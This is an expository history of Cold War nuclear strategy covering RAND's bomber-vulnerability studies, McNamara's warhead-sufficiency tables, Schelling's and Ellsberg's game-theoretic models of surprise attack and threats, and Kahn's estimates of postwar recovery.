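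Wohlstetter and Hoffman assumed that C would be three nautical miles, or about 18,200 feet. A half-megaton warhead could destroy a bomber in the open from 17,400 feet away, so the formula gives a little under a one in two chance of destroying it. A shelter able to resist a pressure of 55 pounds per square inch reduced the lethal radius to about 3,600 feet and the chance to under 3 per cent. A much tougher shelter, which would fail only inside the crater or its lip, reduced the radius to about 600 feet and the chance to less than one in a thousand. Because the formula squares the ratio, cutting the lethal radius by a factor of five cuts the chance of destruction by much more than a factor of five.

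Wohlstetter and Hoffman also considered a manned bomber dropping a 25-megaton bomb with an error of only 1,500 feet. If the lethal radius was 1,800 feet, the same formula gives a chance above 60 per cent of destroying the target. Shelters would therefore protect the force only against inaccurate weapons, and the Air Force would still need warning of a bomber attack. The 55-pound shelter would cost about 567,000 dollars, but nobody yet knew whether engineers could build the tougher shelters or what they would cost.

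### Five per cent

RAND's next full report, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), or R-290, covered both bombers and missiles. It concluded that a well-planned surprise attack could prevent the United States from retaliating on a sizeable scale. It listed four weaknesses: SAC's bases were few and poorly protected, the radar network had large holes, SAC reacted too slowly, and bombers that escaped the first attack might have no orders and nowhere to refuel.

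The staff recommended about fifty measures. They wanted SAC to have warning radar further south, because a sensible enemy would fly around a network that faced north. They also wanted it to keep more aircraft ready to leave, prepare spare airfields where surviving bombers could gather, improve its communications, and shelter its aircraft and crews against missiles. The measures worked only in combination, because more warning would be of little use to crews that could not react to it, and a bomber that escaped but could not refuel would not reach the Soviet Union.

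The programme would cost about 5 per cent of what the Air Force already planned to spend on SAC and its defence, and less than 60 million dollars of that was urgent. RAND reported that about 5 per cent of every budget it had studied should go to ensuring that a significant part of the force would survive. It took no position on whether SAC needed more bombers or fewer.

Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose that paying for protection means having 5 per cent fewer bombers, and that 20 per cent of an unprotected force would survive an attack. The protected force would have more survivors if just over 21 per cent of it survived. If the United States strikes first, however, all of its bombers are available, and the money spent on protection brings no benefit.

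RAND's staff argued that this was why they should judge the force by its survivors. Matching the Soviet Union "plane for plane" was irrelevant to deterrence if one old bomber with one atomic bomb could destroy many modern aircraft on the ground. An enemy facing a large unprotected force, they wrote, "could win if and only if he struck first". They added, "We would invite his attack." Wohlstetter and Hoffman had already seen in 1954 that a government that could not survive a first strike would itself be tempted to make one. Schelling later modeled this mutual fear of attack mathematically.

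Bomber numbers alone cannot establish the claim about inviting an attack. Soviet leaders would also have had to know how vulnerable SAC was, trust their own forces to carry out a complicated plan, and accept the consequences if it went wrong. RAND's staff cited Pearl Harbor as evidence that governments do take such risks. On 26 November 1941 a US Army staff conference thought a Japanese attack improbable because it would be too hazardous. Japanese planners had been debating since April whether the odds of success were 60 to 40 in their favour or against them. Most were pessimistic, but Japan attacked anyway. The case shows that a government may gamble when its opponent expects caution. But Japan in 1941 did not have to fear an atomic reply, so its decision is weak evidence about the Soviet Union in 1956.

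RAND also argued that both sides could protect their forces, though most military planners would have preferred the enemy's to be vulnerable. It called the possibility of protecting American forces the most important element of stability in the military situation.

### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

According to its title page, R-290 could not be quoted or reproduced without permission. Wohlstetter (1958) made the argument public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959. He attacked the belief, which he found almost everywhere, that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. Oppenheimer had compared two such countries to scorpions in a bottle.

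Blackett was among those who believed in this stalemate. In a 1956 book he assured readers that they could safely ignore the possibility of a secret invention that changed everything. A few pages later he wrote that a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile seemed unlikely. Wohlstetter pointed out that such warheads were already being developed, and that this secret fact invalidated Blackett's calculations. Blackett's mistake is evidence against Brodie's view that secrecy was a minor obstacle. Secrecy also meant that Wohlstetter's own readers had to take a good deal on trust.

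The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Soviet attack would be insane even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans only ten bombers with hydrogen bombs. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would arrive. He put the chance that even one bomber would survive such an attack at about one in a million, even with the bombers in extremely strong shelters at ten separate places. Another journalist, Joseph Alsop, thought the Soviet Union would have to hit at least 400 SAC bases in NATO countries at once. Wohlstetter said this was more than ten times the real number.

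He then set out six hurdles for any force that is meant to strike second. It must

- operate safely and affordably for years of peace
- survive the enemy's attack
- receive a decision to retaliate
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel
- get past fighters and missiles
- destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

If 70 per cent of a force gets past each of the last five hurdles, only about 17 per cent gets past all five. Getting past one hurdle often makes another harder. A submarine is hard to find but also hard to contact, and a small missile is easy to hide but cannot carry many decoys to confuse the defence. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters, but the attacker would need about 60 to do the same if the city had good shelters.

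Dispersal was an expensive defense. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost $500 million over five years, while a Soviet missile able to destroy it might cost $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

Wohlstetter had less to say about whether Soviet leaders would want to attack. He observed that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered well, and that its leaders might one day think it riskier to wait than to strike, for example if they were losing a smaller war or feared an American attack. But Germany had forced those losses on the Soviet Union, and the country's recovery did not show that its leaders would choose to suffer such losses again. Wohlstetter showed that retaliation was much harder than most commentators supposed, but he did not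 show how unlikely it had to be before a Soviet government would risk an attack.

Wohlstetter also used the essay to criticize the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was placing in Europe in response to Soviet rockets. These missiles needed permanent bases within easy range of Soviet weapons, their liquid oxygen made them slow to fire, and several governments might have to agree before anyone launched them. Wohlstetter saw this as the same problem that overseas bombers had posed in 1951.

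### How many warheads are enough?

R-290 had left the size of the force open. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, had to settle it, and he brought the language of systems analysis into the budget. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* gives his definition of cost-effectiveness as "combat effectiveness per dollar of outlay". He wanted to know how accurate each weapon was, how well it could get through enemy defences, and how much of the force would survive an enemy first strike.

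Alain Enthoven, an economist from RAND, ran McNamara's systems analysis office. He and his colleague Wayne Smith later published the office's best-known table in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). It lists the estimated damage to the Soviet Union from given numbers of one-megaton warheads, assuming a 1972 population of 247 million. The last column here is calculated from their figures.

| Warheads delivered | Deaths | Share of population | Industry destroyed | Deaths per extra warhead |
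|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% | 370,000 |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% | 150,000 |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% | 55,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 44% | 77% | 33,000 |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% | 18,000 |

The first warheads go to the largest cities, so later ones have to go to smaller places. Doubling the number from 400 to 800 raises industrial damage by only one percentage point. These diminishing returns gave McNamara a reason to refuse requests for more missiles, because at some point another billion dollars would barely increase the damage to the Soviet Union.

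The table counts only warheads that arrive, so the force has to be larger than its figures. If 60 per cent of the missiles survive an attack and two-thirds of the survivors work and get through, the United States needs 1,000 single-warhead missiles to deliver 400 warheads. If only 30 per cent survive, it needs 2,000. Wohlstetter's work on survival therefore directly affected how many missiles to buy, and protecting missiles could substitute for building more.

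The curve does not show how much damage is enough to deter. By the end of his time in office, McNamara's standard was the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, which he called assured destruction. Two hundred delivered warheads would meet it. The standard was a judgment about Soviet leaders rather than the result of a calculation. Someone who thought the loss of Moscow alone would deter them could have read the same table and asked for far fewer warheads. The estimates also left out deaths and damage from fire, so they understated what each warhead would do.

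### What the analysts warned against

RAND's analysts wrote a good deal about how their method could go wrong. The lecture course in Quade's *Analysis for military decisions* (2000 reprint) was meant to show decision-makers the method's weaknesses and possible abuses, and used the air-base study as a case history. Edward Quade, a RAND mathematician, had advised Wohlstetter's team on method.

Wohlstetter's favourite example of a bad criterion was counting only the bombers that survive an attack. By that measure, the best plan is to take the bombers apart and bury them under concrete near the South Pole, where they would be safe but useless against the enemy. He proposed a broader criterion, the lowest cost of destroying a set of targets despite the enemy's attack and defences. He allowed narrow criteria for initial screening, so long as the analyst compared only similar things. An analyst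 could rank two short-range defence missiles by the number of aircraft each could shoot down, but could not compare a 20-mile missile with a 200-mile one that way.

Even the broader criterion measures only the destruction of targets. RAND analysts admitted in *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* that their work could show which targets bombers could reach, but raised many questions about what SAC would accomplish by hitting them. The air-base study has the same limit, since it calculated the cheapest way to destroy 80 per cent of a group of factories but did not address whether bombing Soviet cities served any purpose, which Brodie doubted.

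Analysts also tended to assume that the enemy would not adapt. They would assume a maximum altitude for Soviet fighters, then recommend a bomber that flew slightly higher. The practice study in the RAND course left out Soviet attacks on American bases, and Wohlstetter said that this was no worse than usual. He wanted analysts to set limits on the enemy's total resources, assume it would use them in the most damaging way, and look for the point at which the American plan failed. He also wanted them to consider an enemy that was slow to change, as large bureaucracies often are, because a force should be able to exploit that.

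Hitch examined the problem of plans that depend on one view of the future. In an example that Wohlstetter repeated, a force that relies on overseas bases destroys 100 targets if it keeps the bases and 20 if it loses them. A force of very long-range bombers destroys 50 either way. If there is a 90 per cent chance of keeping the bases, the first force destroys 92 targets on average, so an analyst who goes by the average will choose it, while one who cares only about the worst case will choose the second. Hitch thought both were bad ways to choose. He advised the Air Force to develop more kinds of weapon than it would finally buy, so that it could decide later.

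Wohlstetter considered more options and more things that could go wrong. The United States had bases in a couple of dozen countries and was unlikely to lose them all at once, so a force that could use whichever ones remained might be better than both of Hitch's. He also distinguished storms from enemy attacks. A weak base makes an attack more likely but doesn't affect the weather, so it makes no sense to give an attack a fixed probability.

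Deterrence was hard to model. Wohlstetter said analysts would "make a bow" to it in their prefaces and then calculate how well a force would fight. He described a proposal to spend over a billion dollars on convincing the Soviet Union that SAC was vulnerable somewhere it was not. In a war, Soviet bombs might have fallen harmlessly on the decoy. But the apparent weakness might have persuaded Soviet leaders to start the war, and they would probably have bombed New York and Los Angeles as well. Wohlstetter had no way to quantify deterrence, but he advised analysts to check whether the option that scored best made an attack more tempting, and to qualify their figures if it did.

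Other warnings concerned the analyst. The abstract of Quade's *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis* (1966) lists bias and too little attention to formulating the problem, along with the difficulty of handling what nobody can quantify. RAND's *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) gives the usual advice to put the question before the model, go through the analysis several times, and invent new options as well as eliminate old ones. Herman Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann, who wrote a long memorandum on the method's techniques, noted that many of their hard-headed remarks had come from experience in applied mathematics and were just as relevant there.

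RAND had the most success with the advice to invent options. The air-base team improved on the existing plan by working out how to run and defend a system of refuelling stops, rather than just ranking the choices it was given. But most of these remedies require good judgment about what to include, which a systems analysis cannot supply. Wohlstetter acknowledged this, and claimed only that the method made assumptions explicit and so a little easier to criticise. That was true for officers with the right clearance, but almost nobody else could read R-266 or R-290 when the Air Force was acting on them.

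## Game theory and bargaining: what Schelling and Ellsberg took from it

Wohlstetter's team could estimate how many bombers would survive a surprise attack, but not whether a government would order one. Each government's choice would depend partly on what it expected the other to do. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices, and John Williams had promoted it at RAND since the 1940s. The economists Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg applied some of its tools to nuclear threats. Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked at RAND.

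### Zero-sum games

John von Neumann, a mathematician who later worked on the Manhattan Project, published a paper on game theory in 1928. According to American Heritage, the idea came to him during a game of poker, where a player's winnings depend on everyone else's moves as well as his own. In 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and in December 1947 he became a part-time consultant to RAND.

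A payoff matrix is a table giving each player's result for every combination of choices. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so each cell needs only one number. In an example from a column published by the American Mathematical Society, two players, Row and Column, each secretly write H or T. If both write H, Column pays Row a dollar. If both write T, Row pays Column a dollar. If the letters differ, nobody pays.

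| Row's winnings | Column writes H | Column writes T |
|---|---|---|
| Row writes H | 1 | 0 |
| Row writes T | 0 | −1 |

Row should write H, which cannot lose money and might win some. Column should write T for the same reason. Neither can then do better by switching alone, a result mathematicians call a saddle point. In "Theory of the Reluctant Duelist", which grew out of his undergraduate thesis, Ellsberg complained that this was a dull way to play.

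Many games have no saddle point. Suppose a bomber can fly by a northern or a southern route, and the defender can put its fighters on only one. The bomber's chances of getting through depend on both sides' choices.

| Chance of getting through | Fighters in the north | Fighters in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber flies north | 30% | 90% |
| Bomber flies south | 70% | 50% |

If the bombers always fly south, the defender will wait for them there and half will get through. If they choose at random, flying north a quarter of the time, 60 per cent get through wherever the fighters are. The defender can hold them to 60 per cent by tossing a coin to decide where to send the fighters. Von Neumann proved that every zero-sum game with two players and a limited number of choices has a solution of this kind, as long as the players may randomise.

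Game theory suited duels between aircraft and contests between bombers and air defences because one side's loss was roughly the other's gain, the two sides would meet often enough for averages to matter, and analysts could estimate the odds. According to *Explaining the Long Peace*, military writers applied it to tactics almost at once, and few people objected.

Zero-sum game theory would fit nuclear war poorly, since both sides could lose nearly everything and nobody would fight such a war often enough to average the results. Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that enemies' interests would be completely opposed in a war of extermination, but "otherwise not even in war". He described most international conflicts as variable-sum games, in which some outcomes are worse for both sides than others.

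In a later preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled how much the book had impressed John Strachey, a former Marxist economist who had been defence minister in Britain's Labour government. Strachey had known that enemies could have common interests, but had thought of these as separate from the conflict. He told Schelling he had never understood that a single conflict could contain both common and opposing interests.

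### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects, A and B, in separate cells and invite each to inform on the other. The prison sentences here are illustrative and given in years, with A's first.

| | B stays silent | B talks |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| A talks | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

If prisoner B stays silent, prisoner A can cut his sentence from one year to nothing by talking. If B talks, A can cut it from ten years to five by talking too. B is in the same position, so both talk and serve five years each, instead of the one year each would have served if both had stayed silent. American Heritage applies the story to the arms race by replacing "talk" with "build more weapons". Psychologists later tested in laboratories whether real people play this way.

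In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. The numbers are the value of each hunter's meal.

| | B hunts the stag | B hunts a hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts the stag | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| A hunts a hare | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

A hunter who is sure his partner will stay has no reason to desert him. With these numbers, he should go after a hare only if he thinks his partner is more likely to desert than to stay.

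The two games call for different policies. Reassurance does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each player would defect even if certain that the other would cooperate. The players need an enforceable agreement or different payoffs. In a stag hunt, good evidence of the other side's intentions may be enough. Analysts could tell which game the United States and the Soviet Union were playing only if they knew whether either government would prefer a successful surprise attack to peace, and they could not learn that from the matrix.

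### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) assumed that both governments preferred peace and asked whether they might fight anyway. He began with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same thing.

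In his first model, which he included in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling valued peace at 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being surprised at −0.5. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt. He then added a chance that each side would attack when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides and the other side has chosen peace, choosing peace is worth 0.64 on average and choosing to attack is worth 0.4, so both still choose peace. Above 50 per cent, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At 80 per cent, for example, the figures are 0.04 for peace and 0.1 for attack.

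In the model, either one side's chance of attacking irrationally was high enough by itself to make both attack, or both waited. Schelling had expected the two sides' suspicions to feed on each other and gradually raise the chance of war, but worrying about the other side's worries had no effect.

Schelling got the spiral he was looking for by adding warning systems. A more sensitive system is less likely to miss an attack but more likely to mistake seagulls for bombers and set off "retaliation" against an enemy that has not attacked. If American leaders become more afraid of an attack, they will accept more false alarms. Soviet leaders then have more reason to fear an accidental American attack and to make their own system more sensitive. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, notes that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described a similar danger while Schelling was working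 on the paper. Gromyko imagined two bomber fleets, each sent up on a false alarm, sighting each other over the Arctic and concluding that war had begun.

Schelling's model shows when such a spiral dies out. Suppose that whenever one side's chance of attacking by mistake rises by one percentage point, the other side responds by letting its own rise by half a point. If a new radar fault raises the American chance by one point, the Soviet chance rises by half a point, the American chance by another quarter, and so on. The increases shrink, and the American chance rises by about 1.33 points in total. If each side responded with 1.2 points instead, every increase would be larger than the one before. The spiral dies out when the two responses multiplied together come to less than 1, and in these examples the products are 0.25 and 1.44.

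The first model also had an odd implication, which Schelling explained in a footnote. If both sides would attack because one of them can achieve surprise, that side would gain by visibly giving up the ability or by paying for a better warning system for its enemy. He compared the two governments to distrustful business partners who put separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Schelling credited the physicist Leo Szilard with a similar paradox, that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity from prosecution because only they could convince their government that the country was not preparing to attack.

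These ideas gave Schelling a case for arms control that did not depend on goodwill. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that a country could cooperate with its enemy to guard against surprise attack as part of its military policy, without renouncing that policy.

### Why vulnerable forces were dangerous

An illustrative example shows how much depends on whether forces can survive an attack. The numbers are a government's losses, so lower is better.

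| Outcome | Vulnerable forces | Protected forces |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0 | 0 |
| Striking first | 20 | 50 |
| Both strike at once | 60 | 55 |
| Being struck first | 100 | 60 |

If p is the chance that the other side is about to attack, waiting with vulnerable forces brings an average loss of 100p. Striking brings a loss of 20 if the other side was going to wait and 60 if it was going to attack, or 20 + 40p on average. The two average losses are equal when p is 1 in 3, and above that striking brings the smaller loss.

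Protecting forces increases the losses from striking first, because more of the enemy's weapons survive to retaliate. It also reduces the losses from being struck first, because the victim keeps forces it can use to limit further attacks or bargain for an end to them. The expected loss is now 60p from waiting and 50 + 5p from striking, so striking is the better choice only if p is above about 91 per cent.

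Schelling's general rule used the ratio of the loss from attacking when the other side would have waited to the loss from waiting when the other side attacks. With vulnerable forces, the ratio is 20 to 40, and odds of 1 to 2 are a chance of 1 in 3. With protected forces, it is 50 to 5, and odds of 10 to 1 are a chance of about 91 per cent.

Peace is the best outcome in both columns, and neither government is more hostile in one than the other. But suppose a confusing radar signal leads a government to put the chance of an attack at 40 per cent. It should strike at once if its forces are vulnerable, but wait for better information if they are protected. This is why the strategists came to see vulnerability as the danger to remove. A government can't do much about its enemy's character or abolish false alarms, but it can build shelters and submarines. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling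 told Air Force readers that a force able to survive would help against accidental attacks and false alarms as well as deliberate aggression.

It could also change the usual answers about disarmament. Schelling considered a treaty limiting missiles, where one side needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack. Suppose each missile fired has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If the limit is 200 each, an enemy that fires all 200 leaves about 100, so it would need to hide only a few extra missiles to leave too few. If the limit is 400 each, the enemy needs more than 800, so it would have to hide over 400. On these assumptions, the treaty that allows more missiles is safer.

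The example assumes that leaders think striking first would greatly reduce their losses. If they regarded every nuclear war as equally ruinous, all three war outcomes would have the same number, and they would never gain by striking, however vulnerable the forces were. Wohlstetter had argued against that view, but neither he nor Schelling had evidence of what numbers Soviet leaders would have put in the table.

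### Ellsberg's critical risk

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, dealt with the same problem using four numbers for each government. Three were the values it placed on no war, on striking first and on being struck first, and the fourth was the chance it gave to an attack by the other side. He called the chance at which a government would be indifferent between striking and waiting its critical risk:

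critical risk = (no war − striking first) ÷ (no war − being struck first)

With the losses in the table above, the critical risk is 20 per cent for vulnerable forces and 83 per cent for protected ones. Both figures are lower than under Schelling's rule because Ellsberg left out the case in which both sides strike at once, which makes striking look slightly better. The critical risk reaches 100 per cent when striking first brings no advantage. Ellsberg therefore favoured weapons such as Polaris submarines and protected or mobile missiles, which would survive a Soviet attack without adding much to an American one.

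His main example was the plan to put unprotected, slow-firing missiles in Europe, which Wohlstetter had also attacked. Soviet forces could easily destroy these missiles in a surprise attack, but the United States could do a lot of damage with them if it fired first. A planner who looked only at the cost to the Soviet Union of striking first would still have approved of them, since any extra missile might survive and retaliate. If they raised the Soviet loss from striking first only from 40 to 41, but the loss from being struck first from 60 to 90, the Soviet critical risk would fall from 67 to 46 per cent. The missiles would also make a first strike more attractive to Washington, so Soviet leaders would have more reason to expect one.

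Herman Kahn saw an advantage in a stronger American first strike, because it might deter the Soviet Union from lesser provocations, such as attacking an ally. Ellsberg disagreed, but he acknowledged that the aims conflicted. His formula can reveal such a conflict, though it cannot show how much weight to give each aim. He described his scheme as at most "a machine for asking useful questions", and thought it better than the cruder models that officials used without realizing it.

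The same arithmetic applies to threats. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture given in March 1959, Ellsberg (1968) used a matrix in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Suppose the victim loses 10 by complying, and by resisting loses nothing if the threatener backs down but 100 if the threatener punishes. Resisting is then the better choice only if the chance of punishment is below 10 per cent. A threat that is probably a bluff can therefore succeed if the punishment is severe enough.

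A terrible punishment usually hurts the threatener too, so the victim has good reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg listed four remedies. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he will forfeit if he backs down, make the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or appear irrational. He observed that Hitler had the advantage of actually being irrational. Because both sides estimate the payoffs subjectively, Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail was an art and that logic could not supply the answer.

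### Commitment

Schelling used the word "commitment" to describe how someone gives up some of his own options, or makes them worse for himself, so that others will expect him to carry out a threat or promise. An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, and its enemy knows this. A negotiator with no authority to make concessions may get better terms than one who can agree to anything. Schelling also pointed out that England once punished people severely for paying off the pirates who raided its coast. Pirates have less reason to threaten people who dare not pay, though the law looks cruel to the victims. The secret ballot works in a similar way, since a voter who can't prove how he voted is not worth intimidating.

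The important commitments in nuclear strategy were those to defend other countries, and Schelling returned to them in *Arms and Influence* (1966). In passages reproduced in the blog post *Nations have been known to bluff*, he suggested that a country's threat to defend its own territory is credible even if unstated, but that it has to convince others it would defend places abroad. Troops stationed in an allied country could serve as a trip wire, because an attack on them would be much harder to ignore than an attack on the ally alone.

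Schelling also compared deterrence to a pedestrian stopping a truck by walking in front of it. The collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver, but the driver stops if he believes that the pedestrian will not. In his university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) likewise argues that a threat can be credible even if it would not hurt the opponent more than the person making it, contrary to the common view. He also distinguishes deterrence from compellence, Schelling's term for making an opponent do something or stop doing it. Compellence is often harder because the opponent has to give way visibly. American officials were already attempting it by bombing North Vietnam when *Arms and Influence* appeared.

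A threat also needs a promise not to attack if the enemy complies. If the Soviet government expected an attack either way, it would have no reason to comply. Schelling thought that a great capacity for surprise attack could undermine this promise and tempt the enemy to strike before it lost its weapons. His pedestrian can jump out of the way at the last moment, as long as the driver doesn't know it, but he recognised that two governments might commit themselves to incompatible positions and fight because neither could back down.

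### Focal points

A commitment works by changing what the other side expects. Sometimes, though, opponents need to arrive at the same expectation without being able to talk. If two people have agreed to meet in New York but forgotten to say where, each might go to the information booth at Grand Central Station because it is an obvious place and each expects the other to think of it too. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. It need not be the best or fairest solution.

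Schelling used the idea of focal points to explain how governments might limit a war. A river or a national border can serve as a stopping place because both sides notice it. A rule against nuclear weapons can work the same way, even though one very small atomic bomb might do less damage than a long artillery bombardment. "None" is a clear limit, while two enemies could argue endlessly about "only a few" or "only small ones".

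Focal points also explain how, without a negotiated agreement, Soviet leaders might have matched the restraint in Brodie's plan to spare their cities. Sparing every city might have been a clear enough limit for both sides to recognize, but sparing some while destroying factories and airfields beside others probably would not have been.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

By the late 1950s, the American threat to answer a Soviet attack in Europe with all-out nuclear war was becoming hard to believe, because the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in reply. Schelling proposed threatening to run a risk of war instead, since a government might be willing to do that even though it probably would not start a war deliberately.

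He imagined a European country with a few nuclear weapons that wants Soviet troops out of Hungary. Nobody will believe a threat to devastate the Soviet Union, because the Soviet reply would destroy the country. Instead, the country sends one missile a day over Soviet territory, carrying a nuclear warhead and a random device that may detonate it anywhere. Each day brings some danger of a general war that neither government wants. The Soviet Union can end the danger by leaving Hungary, and the sooner it leaves, the smaller the total risk.

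If a confrontation carries a 2 per cent chance of general war each day, the cumulative chance is about 18 per cent after ten days and 45 per cent after thirty. The growing risk puts pressure on both sides even if neither ever decides to start a war.

Schelling thought some real actions worked partly in this way. Sending an armoured column towards Berlin, if the Soviet Union closed the roads, might achieve little militarily but would put both sides in a situation they might fail to control. He believed that sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 had succeeded because it was risky. On his account, the brink of war is a curved slope that gets steeper further down, rather than a cliff edge where a government can stand safely and decide whether to jump. Someone who goes far enough down the slope may slip and take his opponent with him.

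The uncertainty about retaliation had to come from events outside the leaders' control. If American leaders merely said that they might or might not retaliate, Soviet leaders could work out that they would prefer not to. Schelling argued that governments already had plenty of this uncontrolled uncertainty. Decisions in a crisis depend on who happens to be in the room, which studies are ready and what a subordinate does with delegated authority. Information may also be wrong or misunderstood.

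This clever solution exposes both governments to the same risk. The Soviet Union could create danger too, and the contest would then favour whichever government was more willing to accept it. Leaders are partly bluffing if they know they can halt the process, but giving up that control means they can't correct a mistake. The argument also relies on leaders being able to judge, under great strain, whether the daily risk is 2 per cent or 20. Schelling wrote that neither the person on the slope nor the onlookers could be quite sure how great the risk was.

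### Did game theory shape policy?

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist and prominent game theorist, attacked the strategists in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). He knew the mathematics as well as any of them and accepted it, but he objected to treating war as a problem of calculation and leaving conscience out. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books similarly described game theory as a way of thinking that claimed to bring international conflict close to the certainty of equations. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz was harsher, calling the strategists "new civilian militarists".

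Schelling reviewed Rapoport's book and reduced it to two claims, that strategic thinking was bad and that game theory was to blame. He thought the second was a reasonable guess but wrong. Wilson reports that Schelling held this view for the rest of his life, even after he won the 2005 Nobel prize in economics for work in game theory. Schelling said he had published the two works the committee stressed most before he knew any game theory. The game theorist Martin Shubik had noted in 1961 that Schelling could have used the formal theory but showed little sign of doing so. Barry O'Neill, another game theorist, calls game theory's influence on nuclear strategy a myth.

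Wohlstetter was just as dismissive. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he recalled that Blackett had blamed game theory for dire effects and called RAND's work militarily irrelevant. Wohlstetter had answered him in an essay, "Sin and Games in America", and added in the letter that Blackett had known nothing about the air-base study. The study supports Wohlstetter on the narrow point, since it compared cases and did not solve a game.

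Wilson traces the idea of stability to Schelling's early career as an economist. In the 1940s Schelling built Keynesian models of national income, in which the economy returns to balance after a disturbance. The warning-system model has the same structure and uses the same mathematical test. Wilson also found the typescript in which Wohlstetter introduced the idea of stability into "The Delicate Balance of Terror". In September 1958, a few months after Schelling's paper reached RAND, Wohlstetter wrote that the balance was unstable, crossed out "unstable", and went on to say that devising "a stable equilibrium" would take great ingenuity. He had already recommended protected forces for years, so the new word gave him a better way to explain that policy.

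The resemblance between the two sets of equations is convincing evidence of where Schelling got his technique. Wilson's sharp separation of stability from game theory and from protected forces is less convincing. Schelling's first model is an ordinary payoff matrix, and its threshold depends on how much each side gains by surprise. The padlock footnote, at least in the 1960 book, comes close to the case for protecting both sides' forces.

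*Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in *Dissent*, criticised the strategists on different grounds, arguing that their analyses described policies they had already chosen to support and did not show that those policies were right. This criticism fits Wohlstetter's typescript better than Rapoport's criticism does. But Ellsberg's analysis of the European missiles counts against it, because the framework gave a reason to oppose a weapon that a simpler argument for deterrence would have favoured.

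Much of the disagreement is about what counts as using game theory. Few strategists solved games, and Schelling wrote in 1960 that its promise for international strategy was "so far unfulfilled". He thought it had helped people state problems and clarify concepts, and he blamed social scientists for being too willing to treat strategy as a branch of mathematics. Years later, a journal editor made him remove a few small matrices from an article on arms control in case they intimidated readers. None of this answers Rapoport, whose criticism was about habits of thought. Someone can learn to see a government as a single player with fixed preferences, choosing its best reply to an opponent, without drawing a matrix.

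In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put a paper by Schelling in the president's weekend reading. Schelling advised that if Kennedy used nuclear weapons at all, he should use a few of them selectively, to impress on Soviet leaders the risk of a general war. The proposal came from Schelling's theory of risky threats, and it depended on his judgment that Soviet leaders would respond to a few nuclear explosions by becoming more cautious.

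## Scenarios, crisis games and laboratory experiments

Schelling could not test his judgment about how Soviet leaders would react to a few nuclear explosions, because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. RAND's researchers relied instead on detailed stories about imaginary wars, games in which colleagues acted as governments, and experiments in which people played for pennies.

### Kahn's postwar states

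In 1958 Herman Kahn led a civil defence study that RAND issued as *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense*. His team asked how many Americans would survive an attack under various shelter and evacuation plans, and how long the survivors would need to rebuild. Kahn drew on the study in lectures at Princeton and then in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), a book of more than 600 pages. He called its most famous table "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States". The middle column here is an addition and assumes a US population of 180 million.

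| Dead | Share of population | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1% | 1 |
| 5 million | 3% | 2 |
| 10 million | 6% | 5 |
| 20 million | 11% | 10 |
| 40 million | 22% | 20 |
| 80 million | 44% | 50 |
| 160 million | 89% | 100 |

Kahn argued against the common belief that any nuclear war would be the end of everything and that preparing for one was therefore pointless. Shelters that cut deaths from 40 million to 20 million would save 20 million lives, even though the war would still be the worst disaster in American history. He also asked whether the survivors would envy the dead, and thought that in most of these cases they would not.

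No single calculation produced the table. From the second row on, the death toll doubles at each step, and the recovery times are round numbers. The ten-year figure was based on the most work. Kahn divided the United States into an "A country" of the 50 to 100 largest cities and a "B country" of smaller towns and countryside. His team assumed that an attack had destroyed the main metropolitan areas, estimated how much industry lay outside them, and concluded that the B country could rebuild the A country in about ten years.

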